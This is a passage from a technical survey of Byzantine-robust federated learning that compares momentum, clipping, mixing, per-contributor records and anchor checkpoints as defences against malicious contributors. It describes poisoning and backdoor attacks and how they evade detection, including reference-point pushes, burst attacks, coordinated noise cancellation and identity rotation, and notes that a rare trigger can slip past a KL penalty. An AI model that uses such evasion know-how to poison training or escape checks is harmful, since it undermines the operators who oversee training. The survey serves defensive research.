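Farhadkhani and colleagues extended the guarantee to any share of malicious contributors below one half. Their framework, RESAM, requires the combined update to lie no further from the honest average than λ times the largest distance between two honest updates. The median, the trimmed mean and a variant of Krum all meet this condition, each with its own λ, and a smaller λ gives faster convergence. No rule can have a λ below f/(n − f), where f of the n contributors are malicious. Minimum diameter averaging, which averages the n − f updates that lie closest together, has a λ within a factor of two of this limit. But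 with 11 malicious contributors among 25, it has to compare about 4.5 million groups, so it is practical only for small federations.

### Experiments with momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 contributors, each using batches of 32 images, for 100 passes through the data. They compared training without momentum to training with momentum β = 0.9 and 0.99, under five aggregation rules and four attacks, including *A Little Is Enough* and inner-product manipulation. Momentum generally made training faster and more accurate under every rule, with the clearest gains against those two attacks. Centred clipping did best in almost all the tests and very nearly matched training without an attacker.

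The strength of the attack is uncertain. The main text gives 11 malicious contributors for the inner-product tests and five for the others, but the appendix gives 11 for all of them. The appendix also reports a shift of about 1.06 standard deviations for *A Little Is Enough*. The formula for that shift gives about 1.06 with 11 malicious contributors and only about 0.25 with five, so 11 seems more likely for that attack.

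Larger sets of experiments support the main finding. El Mhamdi and colleagues tested 736 combinations of settings, five times each, with two attacks and six defences. Wherever an attack had cut the best accuracy by at least 20%, moving momentum to the contributors recovered some of the loss, and in more than 60% of those cases it recovered at least 20%.

Farhadkhani and colleagues did 7,560 training runs on three image datasets. With five malicious contributors among 25 on CIFAR-10, or among 15 on MNIST, momentum with β = 0.99 combined with any rule that met their condition gave about the same accuracy as training with no attack. Either could fail without the other. Rules without momentum lost accuracy to *A Little Is Enough*, and adding momentum did not fix a rule that simply discards the longest updates. Centred clipping with β = 0.99 resisted *A Little Is Enough* but did much worse when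 malicious contributors trained on mislabelled images, although it could perform well at β = 0.9.

These runs lasted 800 rounds on MNIST and 2,500 on CIFAR-10. Every contributor took part in every round and had the same kind of data, which are the most favourable conditions for momentum.

### Exploiting the reference point

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) argues that centred clipping had looked safer than it was because earlier attacks were built around the wrong point. Those attacks add a push to the current round's honest average, but the server clips around the previous round's combined update. The gap between the two points uses up part of the clipping radius, and when the server shrinks the malicious update, it shrinks the push along with the gap.

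An attacker can avoid this loss by starting from the server's own reference point, which leaves the whole radius for the push. Contributors can calculate this point because they receive the model before and after each round, and the change between the two versions, divided by the learning rate, is the combined update. Clipping also limits only the length of a difference, not its direction.

The attack that Özfatura and colleagues tested pushes at right angles to the reference point. Once a push gets past the defence, it becomes part of the next reference point, much as accepted chaff helped define normal traffic for the network detectors. Momentum contributes to the problem by keeping the reference point steady from round to round, so a push at right angles to it also keeps a steady direction.

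They measured how closely updates pointed towards the reference point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. With a radius of 0.1 and β = 0.9, the average honest update scored 0.2 and the malicious one 0.77, so a server that flagged updates at large angles to the reference point would have flagged the honest ones.

The tests used 25 contributors, including five malicious ones who knew everyone's data. With centred clipping, the attack reduced accuracy by up to 33% according to the abstract, and by nearly 35% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100 according to the results section. The CIFAR losses came at β = 0.99, the setting that had looked safest. On FashionMNIST, an easier dataset, the loss was only 5% to 7% when contributors had the same kind of data. The attack also harmed the trimmed mean and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the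 updates), even with momentum.

These failures are consistent with the convergence theorems, which apply when β approaches 1 and the learning rate approaches zero as the run gets longer. The experiments held β fixed and cut the learning rate once, three quarters of the way through. Operators who use momentum will probably also keep its settings fixed, so the experiments are a better guide than the theorems to what they should expect.

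A separate test by Özfatura and colleagues directly supports the idea that small pushes do harm by adding up in the same direction. They ran *A Little Is Enough* against the trimmed mean twice, once as usual and once with the sign of the shift reversed every other round. The shifts were the same size in both runs, but the model trained normally when they alternated. Successive shifts in the usual attack were already closely aligned without momentum, scoring 0.94 on the same scale, and the score rose to 0.999 at β = 0.99. Momentum therefore makes hidden pushes smaller but also more consistent in direction.

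They propose making the reference point hard to predict. The server sorts contributors by how closely their updates agree with the old reference point and divides them into clusters. It then forms small groups by drawing one contributor at random from each cluster. It processes the groups in turn, clipping each group's average around the previous group's result, so it uses the old, predictable point only for the first group. With β = 0.9, this method came close to normal accuracy under all the attacks they tried. It is weaker when malicious contributors fall into several clusters, because some groups then contain more than one of them. *A Little Is Enough* can cause this because its updates stay near the honest average instead of near the reference point.

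Özfatura and colleagues also dispute the claim that the radius, τ, hardly matters. Karimireddy and colleagues had varied τ from 0.1 to 1,000 without momentum and found the final accuracy stable, but Özfatura and colleagues found that training became prone to divergence when τ was 10 or higher. They also found that when contributors had different data, a τ of 0.1 with β = 0.99 kept the model from learning properly even with no attacker. They suggest that such a small radius, together with the low weight that momentum gives each new gradient, lets too little information through.

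### Lasting differences between honest contributors

Momentum averages away the part of an honest update that changes from round to round but leaves the constant part unchanged. The 60 commuters whose bus is always ten minutes late each have a running average of 10 minutes at any β, and the other 540 have averages of 0.

Suppose the noise in one parameter has a standard deviation of 1 and honest contributors' true gradients differ with a standard deviation of 0.5. Without momentum, the total spread is √(1 + 0.25), or 1.12. Momentum reduces it to 0.55 at β = 0.9 and 0.505 at β = 0.99. An attacker can still hide a push of about 0.5, however long the memory is.

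Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, showed how much damage this can do. They gave each contributor images of only some digits and tested the usual rules, first with no attacker and an unequal number of images per digit. Then they used equal numbers and made five of the 25 contributors malicious, with each malicious contributor copying one honest contributor in every round. No check can reject the copies without also rejecting the original, but they give that contributor's data too much weight. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, with and without differences in data.

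| Aggregation rule | No attacker, same data | No attacker, different data | Copying, same data | Copying, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

Krum and the two medians rely on there being a typical contributor, and there isn't one when each contributor holds different digits. Centred clipping did much better because it keeps part of every contributor's update.

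Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a remedy called bucketing, which mixes contributors' updates before the server looks for outliers. In each round, the server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of s, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the group averages. On average, the squared distance between two honest group averages is s times smaller than between two individual honest updates.

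In the bus example with no attacker, the median of the 600 individual reports is 0, but the right answer is 1. If the reports are split into random groups of ten, each group's average delay in minutes equals the number of its members who board at the late stop. That number is 0 in about 35% of groups and 1 in about 39%, so the median of the group averages is 1.

But one malicious member can spoil a whole group. If 10% of contributors are malicious, about 65% of groups of ten will contain at least one, and the median fails. Bucketing can multiply the malicious share by up to the group size s, so groups have to be small enough to keep that share within the rule's limit. For the median, with 10% of contributors malicious, groups can have at most four members.

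Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, object that random groups help only on average. An unlucky shuffle can put similar contributors together and leave the groups about as different as the individuals were. They propose nearest-neighbour mixing, which is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including the update itself, and then applies a robust rule.

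For the seven commuters, n − f is 6, so mixing replaces each proposal with the average of itself and its five nearest neighbours. For each honest proposal, those six are the honest ones, and their average is (4.0, 2.0). The malicious proposal is averaged with five honest ones and becomes (−3.7, 6.7). The median of the seven mixed proposals equals the honest average, whereas the median of the original proposals was 0.6 away from it. The gain is smaller when malicious updates lie close to honest ones and enter their averages. The server also has to compare every pair of updates, as Krum does.

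Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing brings the median, the geometric median and Krum to the best possible order of error. They also combine mixing with worker momentum, using mixing to handle lasting differences and momentum to handle noise. They report that this combination clearly outperformed earlier methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

But in the worst case, even the best algorithm leaves a squared gradient of order (f/n)ζ², where ζ² again measures the lasting differences between honest contributors. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (2024) points out that no guarantee is possible without some limit on these differences, because a malicious contributor could otherwise send anything and pass as an honest contributor with unusual data.

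The error can disappear if the model is flexible enough to suit everyone. A bus model with a separate guess for each stop could fit all 600 commuters, and once the guesses were right, no commuter would propose a change. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the exact minimum when the differences between honest gradients fade in this way as the model improves. Large neural networks may come close to this on their training data, but an operator cannot count on it when users want different things from the same model.

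### Momentum in newer training methods

Sending a full list of gradients every round uses a lot of bandwidth, and recent work has combined momentum with compression. In *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026), each contributor takes a running average of its gradients and then a running average of that average. The contributor sends only a compressed version of the change in this second average since its last message, and the server adds the change to its copy of that contributor's average.

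At β = 0.9, averaging twice reduces the noise variance to 2.6% of its original value, compared with 5.3% for averaging once. It also doubles the average age of the gradients, to 18 rounds. A single average with the same age would reduce the variance to 2.7%, so by this measure averaging twice is barely better than averaging once with a longer memory. The paper also claims faster training, and includes a variant that corrects old gradients for the model's movement. The contributor calculates the gradient of its new data at both the current and the previous parameters, and uses the difference to correct its running average. This reduces the lag but requires a second gradient calculation per round.

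*Byzantine-Robust Muon* carries worker momentum over to Muon, an optimiser that uses the momentum only to choose a direction and takes a step of fixed size. The paper's analysis shows that a step of size η changes the loss by at most

−η‖∇f‖ + 2η‖∇f − m‖ + Lη²/2

where ∇f is the true gradient, m is the combined momentum and the lengths of both gradient terms use a measure suited to the optimiser. Apart from the small last term, the loss is certain to fall only if the error in the combined momentum is less than half the length of the true gradient. Late in training the true gradient is short, so even a small hidden push can exceed that limit. The optimiser would still take a full-sized step.

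## Keeping a record of each contributor

With worker momentum, each contributor keeps its own history, and old gradients fade out of it. A server can instead keep its own total of everything each contributor has sent and remove contributors whose totals stray too far. Because a steady push adds up faster than noise, a long enough record can reveal a push that is invisible in any single round.

### Running totals

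Alistarh and colleagues designed the first method of this kind, ByzantineSGD. They assume that honest contributors draw on the same data and that no honest gradient ever lies further than V from the true one. The server adds up each contributor's gradients from the first round onwards. As a reference, it picks any contributor whose total is close to the totals of more than half of the group. It then permanently removes everyone whose total lies further from the reference than

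4V√(T · ln(16nT/q))

where n is the number of contributors, T is the length of the run and q is the chance of failure that the operator accepts. The logarithm makes the threshold wide enough to hold for every honest contributor in every round. The model moves by the average gradient of those who remain.

The next table shows this calculation for 100 contributors, V = 1 and a 1% chance of failure, assuming the reference matches the honest average.

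| Length of the run | Threshold | Rounds until a push of 0.5 crosses it | Smallest steady push that ever crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 550 | never | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 1,840 | 3,680 | 0.18 |
| 100,000 | 6,130 | 12,300 | 0.061 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,300 | 40,600 | 0.020 |

A longer record detects smaller pushes but takes longer to detect large ones. The thresholds are also very cautious. If the noise in each gradient has length 1, an honest contributor's total typically strays by only 100 over 10,000 rounds, about an eighteenth of the limit.

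Even so, to stay hidden over 10,000 rounds, a malicious contributor has to keep its average push below 0.18. If 10% of contributors are malicious, together they can move the average by 0.018 per round instead of 0.1. In the earlier bowl example, this reduces the final drift from 10 to 1.8 and the excess loss from 0.5 to 0.017.

The gradient total misses one kind of attack. A contributor could push the model away from the minimum and reverse the push each time the model crosses to the other side. These pushes cancel in the total but still do harm. ByzantineSGD therefore keeps a second total for each contributor, which adds up the inner product of each gradient with the model's displacement from its starting point. A contributor has to stay within the limits on both totals.

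Alistarh and colleagues prove that for a convex loss (one with a single valley) the excess loss is then at most of order

LD²/T + DV/√(nT) + δDV/√T

ignoring logarithms, where L limits how quickly the gradient changes and D is the furthest the model may move from its start. The first two terms are present without an attacker. The third is the cost of having malicious contributors, and it matches the lower bound for all methods, so no other record could do much better under these assumptions.

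### Why the totals need windows

If a defence judges each contributor by a total over the whole run, an attacker can use all its permitted deviation at any time. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, exploited this weakness to attack ByzantineSGD on an image classifier with ten contributors, four of them malicious. These four behaved honestly except during five consecutive passes through the data, when they multiplied their gradients by −5. Their totals over the whole run stayed within the range an honest contributor could plausibly reach. A burst early in training made the parameters overflow within one pass. Near the end of training, the same attack cut accuracy to 11% within two passes, and accuracy never recovered above 40%.

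This doesn't contradict the convex guarantee. When the loss is convex, gradients from honest contributors bring the model back after a burst, and the guarantee concerns the model's average position over the run. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the network may not recover.

SafeguardSGD, the method that Allen-Zhu and colleagues proposed instead, keeps two totals for each contributor, one over a short window and one over a long window. Both restart from zero at fixed intervals. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the limit for each total is proportional to the square root of its window's length, and a contributor who exceeds either limit is permanently excluded. In the theory, the short window lasts about 1/η rounds, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.01, the window lasts 100 rounds. Ignoring constants, a hidden burst can then add up to about 10 and move the parameters by 0.1. A limit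 set for a million rounds would allow a burst of 1,000, which would move them by 10.

The proof uses the short window to show that the loss keeps falling. It uses the long one to show that the model doesn't get stuck at a saddle point, where the loss is flat but still falls away in some direction. An operator who only wants the gradient to become small needs just one window. Reaching a gradient of length ε then takes about

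(δ² + 1/n) · Δ/ε⁴

rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, where Δ is again the starting loss minus the minimum. With 10% of 600 contributors malicious, this is seven times as many rounds as with no attacker. For worker momentum, the same comparison gave a factor of 61.

That advantage depends on the bound on the noise. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that their results still hold if large gradients are possible but as rare as under a normal distribution. If large gradients are more common than that, as Karimireddy and colleagues say is typical of language tasks, an honest contributor with one enormous gradient could cross the limit and be permanently excluded.

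Lasting differences in data cause a worse problem. The totals of the 60 commuters whose bus is always ten minutes late move another ten minutes away from everyone else's each round. The limit grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so with a long enough window the server would remove all 60 commuters and lower its guess from 1 minute to 0.

Windows also weaken the protection against slow drift, because an attacker can hide more pushes in each new window. Under the thresholds in the table, a contributor can hide pushes that add up to 20,300 if its total covers a million rounds. If those rounds are split into a hundred windows of 10,000, it can hide 1,840 in each, or 184,000 altogether. Honest gradients will cancel much of this where the data constrain the model. But in directions that hardly affect the loss on honest data, hidden drift again grows in proportion to time. The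 theorem doesn't rule this out because it is about the loss.

### How SafeguardSGD performed

Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested SafeguardSGD on the same kind of image classifier, again with four malicious contributors out of ten. Training lasted 140 passes through CIFAR-10, or about 70,000 rounds, and SafeguardSGD used windows of 500 and 3,000 rounds. Without the malicious contributors, the model reached 91.7% accuracy. The table gives the percentage accuracy under attack. The Zeno rule keeps the updates that most reduce the loss on a few examples held by the server.

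| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Median | Krum | Zeno |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Little Is Enough*, shift of 0.3 | 91.8 | 21.4 | 21.5 | 33.4 |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1 | 22.0 | 57.0 | 22.4 |
| Gradients 1,000 rounds old | 91.4 | 29.4 | 61.8 | 77.3 |
| Reversed gradients at 0.6 of their length | 89.3 | 21.4 | 12.5 | 74.5 |
| Reversed gradients at 0.7 of their length | 92.1 | 21.6 | 15.2 | 33.4 |

Krum's guarantee doesn't cover four malicious contributors out of ten, but even with three, Krum reached only 22.4% against *A Little Is Enough*.

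SafeguardSGD found all four attackers using *A Little Is Enough* within 150 rounds. The earlier distance calculation explains why. After t rounds, the squared distance between two honest totals is about 2dσ²t, and the squared distance between a malicious total and an honest one is about

dσ²(t + z²t²)

In a single round with z = 0.3, the malicious update is closer to the honest ones than they are to each other. When each contributor's updates are added up, this reverses after about 11 rounds (1/z²), and after 100 rounds the malicious total should be 2.2 times as far from the honest totals as they are from each other. Allen-Zhu and colleagues measured these distances after 100 rounds and found that the honest totals were between 5.3 and 6.3 apart, while the malicious ones were at least 12.5 from them.

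In these tests, the server replaced the cautious theoretical limit with 1.5 times the contributors' approximate median distance from the reference, with a fixed minimum. At round 100 this comes to about 9.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed the last two attacks in the table against their own method. At 0.6 of the normal length, reversed gradients never crossed the limits, so the server removed nobody. Accuracy fell by about two points on CIFAR-10 and from 68% to 60% on the harder CIFAR-100. At 0.7, the server caught one to four of the attackers in each CIFAR-10 run, and accuracy recovered.

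These are good results over an unusually long run. But there were only ten contributors, all with the same kind of data, and all took part in every round.

### Suspicious similarity and suspicious change

SafeguardSGD treats a contributor as honest if its total resembles most others, whereas FoolsGold, an earlier defence against fake accounts (called sybils), treats close resemblance as suspicious. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) showed the danger of sybils using ten honest contributors who each held images of a different digit. One fake account that labelled 1s as 7s made the model misread 36% of 1s. Two such accounts made it misread 96%, because they outnumbered the only honest contributor with any 1s.

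FoolsGold adds up each contributor's updates over all rounds and measures the angle between every pair of totals. It gives less weight to contributors whose totals point in nearly the same direction. It ignores length because an attacker can freely change the length of an update, while changing its direction weakens the attack. The method doesn't need an estimate of how many attackers there are. Fung and colleagues report that it did better than earlier defences against mislabelled data and backdoors on four datasets.

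The history matters here because noise hides the similarity in any one round. Suppose two accounts share a push of length b per round and each adds independent noise of length s. After t rounds, the cosine of the angle between their totals (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is about

b²t / (b²t + s²)

For a push a tenth as large as the noise, this is 0.01 after one round, 0.5 after 100 and 0.91 after 1,000.

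Two honest contributors with the same data also share a component, the true gradient, so their totals become more alike too. FoolsGold therefore depends on honest contributors having different data, whereas SafeguardSGD depends on them having similar data. An operator who doesn't know how similar the contributors' data is could choose a defence that removes honest contributors.

FLDetector uses a third sign, inconsistency over time. It predicts each contributor's next update from the previous one and from how the model has changed since, and flags contributors whose updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. This is a reasonable defence against attacks that change direction from round to round. But PoisonedFL's steady pushes are easy to predict, which may be why FLDetector failed against them in tests by Xie, Fang and Gong.

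| Defence | What it finds suspicious | Honest contributors it may punish | Attackers it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeguardSGD | A total far from the majority's | Those with unusual data | Those whose totals stay within the limits |
| FoolsGold | A total that points the same way as another's | Those with similar data | A lone attacker, or accomplices who make their updates differ |
| FLDetector | Updates that don't follow from earlier ones | Those whose updates vary a lot | Those who push steadily |

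PoisonedFL's fixed direction should make it easy for the first two defences to catch. Each contributor in those tests took part in about a tenth of the 6,000 or more rounds, which is enough to build up a record. Xie, Fang and Gong did not include either defence in their comparison, so this remains a prediction, and differences between honest contributors' data could make it wrong.

FLDetector also has trouble with simpler attacks. In the experiments in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), it often missed malicious contributors because honest contributors had different data, which made their updates hard to tell from malicious ones. The paper proposes FLForensics, a tool that instead uses stored records after training to trace an input the finished model gets wrong to the contributors responsible. It identified them with perfect or nearly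 perfect accuracy in every experiment. A variant that examined only the misclassified input wrongly flagged more than 10% of honest contributors on CIFAR-10, since some honest contributors also influence how the model handles that input. The tool can't help until someone notices an error, and errors caused by a quiet backdoor may never be noticed.

Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) propose a more recent defence, *GShield*, which records what honest updates normally look like. The server collects updates during some initial rounds, finds the largest cluster of similar ones, and calculates the mean and spread of their similarity scores. In later rounds, it keeps only the updates whose scores fit this profile. The researchers report that accuracy on the class under attack rose by 43% to 65% once the server had filtered out malicious and poor-quality contributors.

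GShield assumes there are no attackers in the initial rounds. Its profile describes honest updates in general, not any one contributor's history, so a push that fits the profile once can fit it every time. The tests used attackers who mislabelled their data, a much cruder method than a within-variance attack.

### Contributors without a lasting identity

Keeping a record of each contributor works only if contributors return under the same name. An attacker who can open new accounts can switch to a new one whenever the current account's total nears the limit. In the example with a limit of 1,840, one account can push at the full length of 1 for 1,840 rounds, so about 540 accounts used one after another could keep up a full-length push for a million rounds.

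FoolsGold makes fake accounts less useful to an attacker while they are active together, but it also needs a history for each account. Fung and colleagues, who proposed it, assume that an attacker can get past any account verification.

In a system like Google's keyboard training, there is hardly any history to keep, since the average phone's total would contain only two or three updates. Storage would also be a problem, because keeping one total for each of 8.5 million phones takes 34 terabytes for a model with a million four-byte parameters. FoolsGold would also have to compare about 36 trillion pairs. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) gives memory and pairwise comparison as the reasons FoolsGold doesn't scale well.

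Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so the server can't keep a record of what each contributor sent. Fung and colleagues state that their defence, FoolsGold, requires secure aggregation to be switched off. Operators therefore have to choose between hiding each person's updates and being able to recognise someone who pushes the model in the same direction every time.

Differential privacy, another common protection, leaves individual updates visible but has contributors add random noise to them, so that nobody can learn much about any single training example. The noise also makes malicious updates harder to detect. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had malicious contributors hide a backdoor by replacing the required noise with coordinated noise. Each update looks normal on its own, but the noise cancels when the server adds the updates together,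 leaving the backdoor at full strength. The attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against six defences on four datasets.

Those six defences compare updates or models within a round, and keeping a running total for each contributor might work better. Noise that is fresh each round averages out over many rounds, but the number of rounds needed to expose a push grows with the square of the noise, so ten times as much noise requires a hundred times as many rounds. Attackers could also reuse the same cancelling vectors in every round, which would keep their totals from ever looking alike.

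An attacker can also take over different honest machines at different times, so the group of malicious machines changes during training. No record helps if this group can change every round, but Dorfman and colleagues studied the case where it changes less often. A long memory is then a weakness, because a machine's malicious rounds still affect its record after it becomes honest again. In a run of 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors, ByzantineSGD uses the history of all 10,000, SafeguardSGD about 300 and worker momentum about 100.

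In one study, 17 contributors trained a digit recogniser, and eight of them were chosen at random to be malicious, with a new draw every K rounds. Worker momentum with β = 0.99 failed at K = 100, but with β = 0.9 it still did well at K = 20. These limits roughly match the memory of each setting, 1/(1 − β), which is 100 rounds for β = 0.99 and 10 for β = 0.9. The study's own method, which varies the batch size and needs no memory, did about equally well at every K down to 5.

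An attacker can exploit this weakness. Dorfman and colleagues describe an attack on worker momentum in which the attacker moves from one group of machines to the next before the bias in the previous group's averages has faded. Eventually every machine's average is biased, even if the machine is currently honest. This takes only about √T changes of group in a run of T rounds.

SafeguardSGD can tolerate some changes of identity if the server readmits everyone at the end of each long window and starts again. In tests with these resets, it kept its accuracy against the *A Little Is Enough* attack. Dorfman and colleagues object that attackers have no reason to wait for the end of a window to change identity.

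### Rounds with a malicious majority

Many federated systems select only a few contributors per round. Even if malicious contributors are a small minority overall, a random draw will sometimes give them a majority. If the server combines contributions with a rule such as the median, they can then set that round's update to anything they like, unless the server also limits the update's length.

If p is the chance of a malicious majority in one round, and rounds are independent, the chance of at least one in W rounds is

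1 − (1 − p)ᵂ

which approaches 1 as W grows, however small p is. In the next table, 20% of a large population is malicious.

| Contributors per round | Chance in one round | In 100 rounds | In 1,000 rounds | In 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | 99.7% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 69% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 21 | 0.10% | 9% | 62% | 99.99% |
| 31 | 0.009% | 0.9% | 8% | 59% |
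| 101 | about 1 in 100 billion | almost 0 | almost 0 | under 0.00001% |

The risk falls very quickly as the number of contributors per round grows. It is negligible with 6,500 phones in a round, but a small federation that trains for years should expect some rounds where it happens.

Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, analysed this risk for networks that include satellites, where contributors are often out of reach. They simulated 200 contributors, 15% of them malicious, and counted a round as exposed if at least a third of its participants were malicious. When each contributor took part in 2% of rounds, so that a round had about four participants on average, more than 21% of rounds were exposed. At that rate, the chance of at least one exposed round in ten is about 91%.

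Maric and Abbas stress that an exposed round doesn't necessarily damage the model. But in a simulation of 300 rounds with reversed gradients and the median, the model's squared error levelled off near 0.01 when contributors took part in 3% of rounds, and fell below 0.001 when they took part in 30%.

Attackers who choose when to take part can increase their share of a round. If 15% of contributors are malicious and take part three times as often as honest ones, they make up about 35% of the average round.

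Maric and Abbas suggest that the server should skip any round with fewer than eight participants or, better, hold the updates until it has eight. Both methods removed the late jumps in error in their simulations, and holding updates avoided most of the delay that skipping caused. If 15% of all participants are malicious, though, even a group of eight has about a 10% chance of being at least one-third malicious and a 2% chance of being at least half malicious.

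*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026) has the server store the latest momentum average from every contributor. In each round, the server applies a robust rule to all the stored averages, including those of contributors who aren't taking part. If 20% of all contributors are malicious, 20% of the stored averages come from them, even in a round where most of the participants are malicious.

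Each contributor's stored average must shrink at a rate that balances what new gradients add. Suppose each contributor takes part in 10% of rounds and a new gradient has a weight of 0.1. The method shrinks every stored average by 1% per round, whether or not its contributor takes part, then adds 0.1 times the new gradient to each participant's average. Because each contributor takes part in one round in ten, the expected addition per round is 0.01 times a gradient, which balances the 1% shrinkage. The server could instead shrink an average by 10% only when its contributor takes part. This gives the same result on average but adds noise, because how much of each old average survives then depends on chance.

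Otsuka and colleagues prove that the method is robust, and they tested it on CIFAR-10. With 20% of contributors malicious and 10% participation, it was the most accurate of the methods compared, while existing methods failed. They say that earlier methods for partial participation either needed large batches or did not address rounds in which most participants were malicious.

The stored averages are useful only if the model hasn't changed much since the contributor's last visit. If 10% of contributors take part in each round, the average gap between visits is ten rounds. In Google's keyboard training, the gap would be about 1,300 of the 3,000 rounds, so most of the stored averages would describe a much earlier model.

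## Anchoring the model to a saved checkpoint

A server that can't recognise returning contributors can still measure how far the model has moved from an anchor checkpoint, a saved and vetted version used as a fixed reference. This requires no record of who sent which update, so it works with secure aggregation and with phones that take part only two or three times. An operator can penalise differences from the anchor in the model's parameters or outputs, set a hard limit on total displacement, or return to the anchor and retrain.

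### Penalties and hard limits

The simplest penalty adds

(λ/2)‖w − a‖²

to the training loss, where w is the current list of parameters, a is the anchor's and λ sets the strength. The penalty acts like a spring, because its pull, λ(w − a), grows with the distance. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, call it L2-SP, for "starting point". They took image classifiers trained on large general collections and trained them further on smaller sets, such as photographs of 120 dog breeds. With ordinary weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, the networks lost between 14 and 24 percentage points of accuracy on their original task. With L2-SP they lost about 4 to 5. L2-SP also raised accuracy on the new tasks by 1 to 5 points, with larger gains where there were fewer new images. An anchor can therefore help learning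 when new data are scarce.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gives each parameter its own spring. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, add

Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ(wᵢ − aᵢ)²

where Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how strongly parameter i affects the model's predictions on the old data. Near a minimum it equals the curvature of the old loss. They trained a digit recogniser on a series of tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. Without a penalty, the network forgot the old tasks. With equal springs on all parameters it remembered the first task but couldn't learn the next one properly, and with EWC it did both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, a replication under the same title, also found much less forgetting, at the price of slightly poorer learning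 of new tasks. The experiments with L2-SP and EWC all used ordinary data and no attacker.

Language-model training usually penalises changes in outputs instead. If π(y) is the probability that the current model gives answer y to a prompt, and πₐ(y) is the anchor's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(π‖πₐ) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/πₐ(y)), summed over all possible answers.

The KL divergence is measured in nats. The operator trains the model to maximise its average reward minus β times this divergence. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) approximates the divergence for small parameter changes δ as ½δᵀFδ, where F is the full Fisher information matrix. A KL penalty therefore has nearly the same form as EWC when the model is close to the anchor.

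A KL penalty covers only the prompts on which the operator measures it. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million and the model's answers to those prompts diverge from the checkpoint's by 10 nats, the average divergence rises by only 0.00001 nats, which is far too little for the penalty to prevent the change.

A hard limit moves the model back to a sphere of radius R around the anchor whenever it leaves:

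w ← a + (w − a) · min(1, R/‖w − a‖)

No push can carry the model beyond R, however strong or long-lasting it is. The convergence guarantee for ByzantineSGD already assumes a boundary of this kind. But the boundary also limits honest learning. Suppose R is 5 and the honest optimum has moved 10 away, in a direction with curvature 0.01. Without an attacker, the model would move 5 towards it. If malicious contributors also push with a strength of 0.1 in a direction that honest data do not constrain, the model settles 2.9 towards the honest optimum and 4.1 in the attackers' direction.

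### What a fixed anchor costs

The earlier bowl example shows what a penalty does to drift. With an anchor at the bottom of the bowl, a steady push b changes the distance x by

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η(b − μxₜ − λxₜ)

and the model stops at x = b/(μ + λ). With b = 0.1, μ = 0.01 and λ = 0.09, it stops at 1 instead of 10.

Now suppose there is no attacker but the world changes, so that the best value moves from 0 to D. Honest data pull with strength μ(D − x) and the anchor pulls back with λx. They balance at

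x = D · μ/(μ + λ)

If D is 10, the model again stops at 1, nine short of the new optimum. The two cases give the same answer because a steady push b affects the model exactly as a true optimum that has moved to b/μ would, so the anchor limits both equally. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine derived the same split for L2-SP, under what they call highly simplifying assumptions. In each direction, the model ends at a weighted average of the new optimum and the starting point, with weights μ/(μ + λ) and λ/(μ + λ).

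The next table varies the curvature, with b = 0.1 and λ = 0.09 held fixed. The last column gives the excess loss on honest data if the honest optimum moves by 10 and the anchor holds the model back.

| Curvature μ | Final drift without an anchor | Final drift with an anchor | Share of honest learning kept | Excess loss from blocked learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.53 | 53% | 1.12 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.41 |
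| 0.001 | 100 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 0.05 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.1% | 0.005 |
| 0 | no limit | 1.1 | none to keep | 0 |

The anchor is most useful in directions that the honest data constrain least. Even in a completely free direction, it limits the drift to b/λ, or 1.1, and it barely interferes with learning there. It also removes drift after the attack ends. With η = 1, a displacement in a free direction shrinks by 9% per round, whereas without an anchor it would be permanent. The anchor mainly hinders learning in directions with substantial curvature, where the honest data are informative and would have limited the drift anyway.

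### Why a moving reference fails

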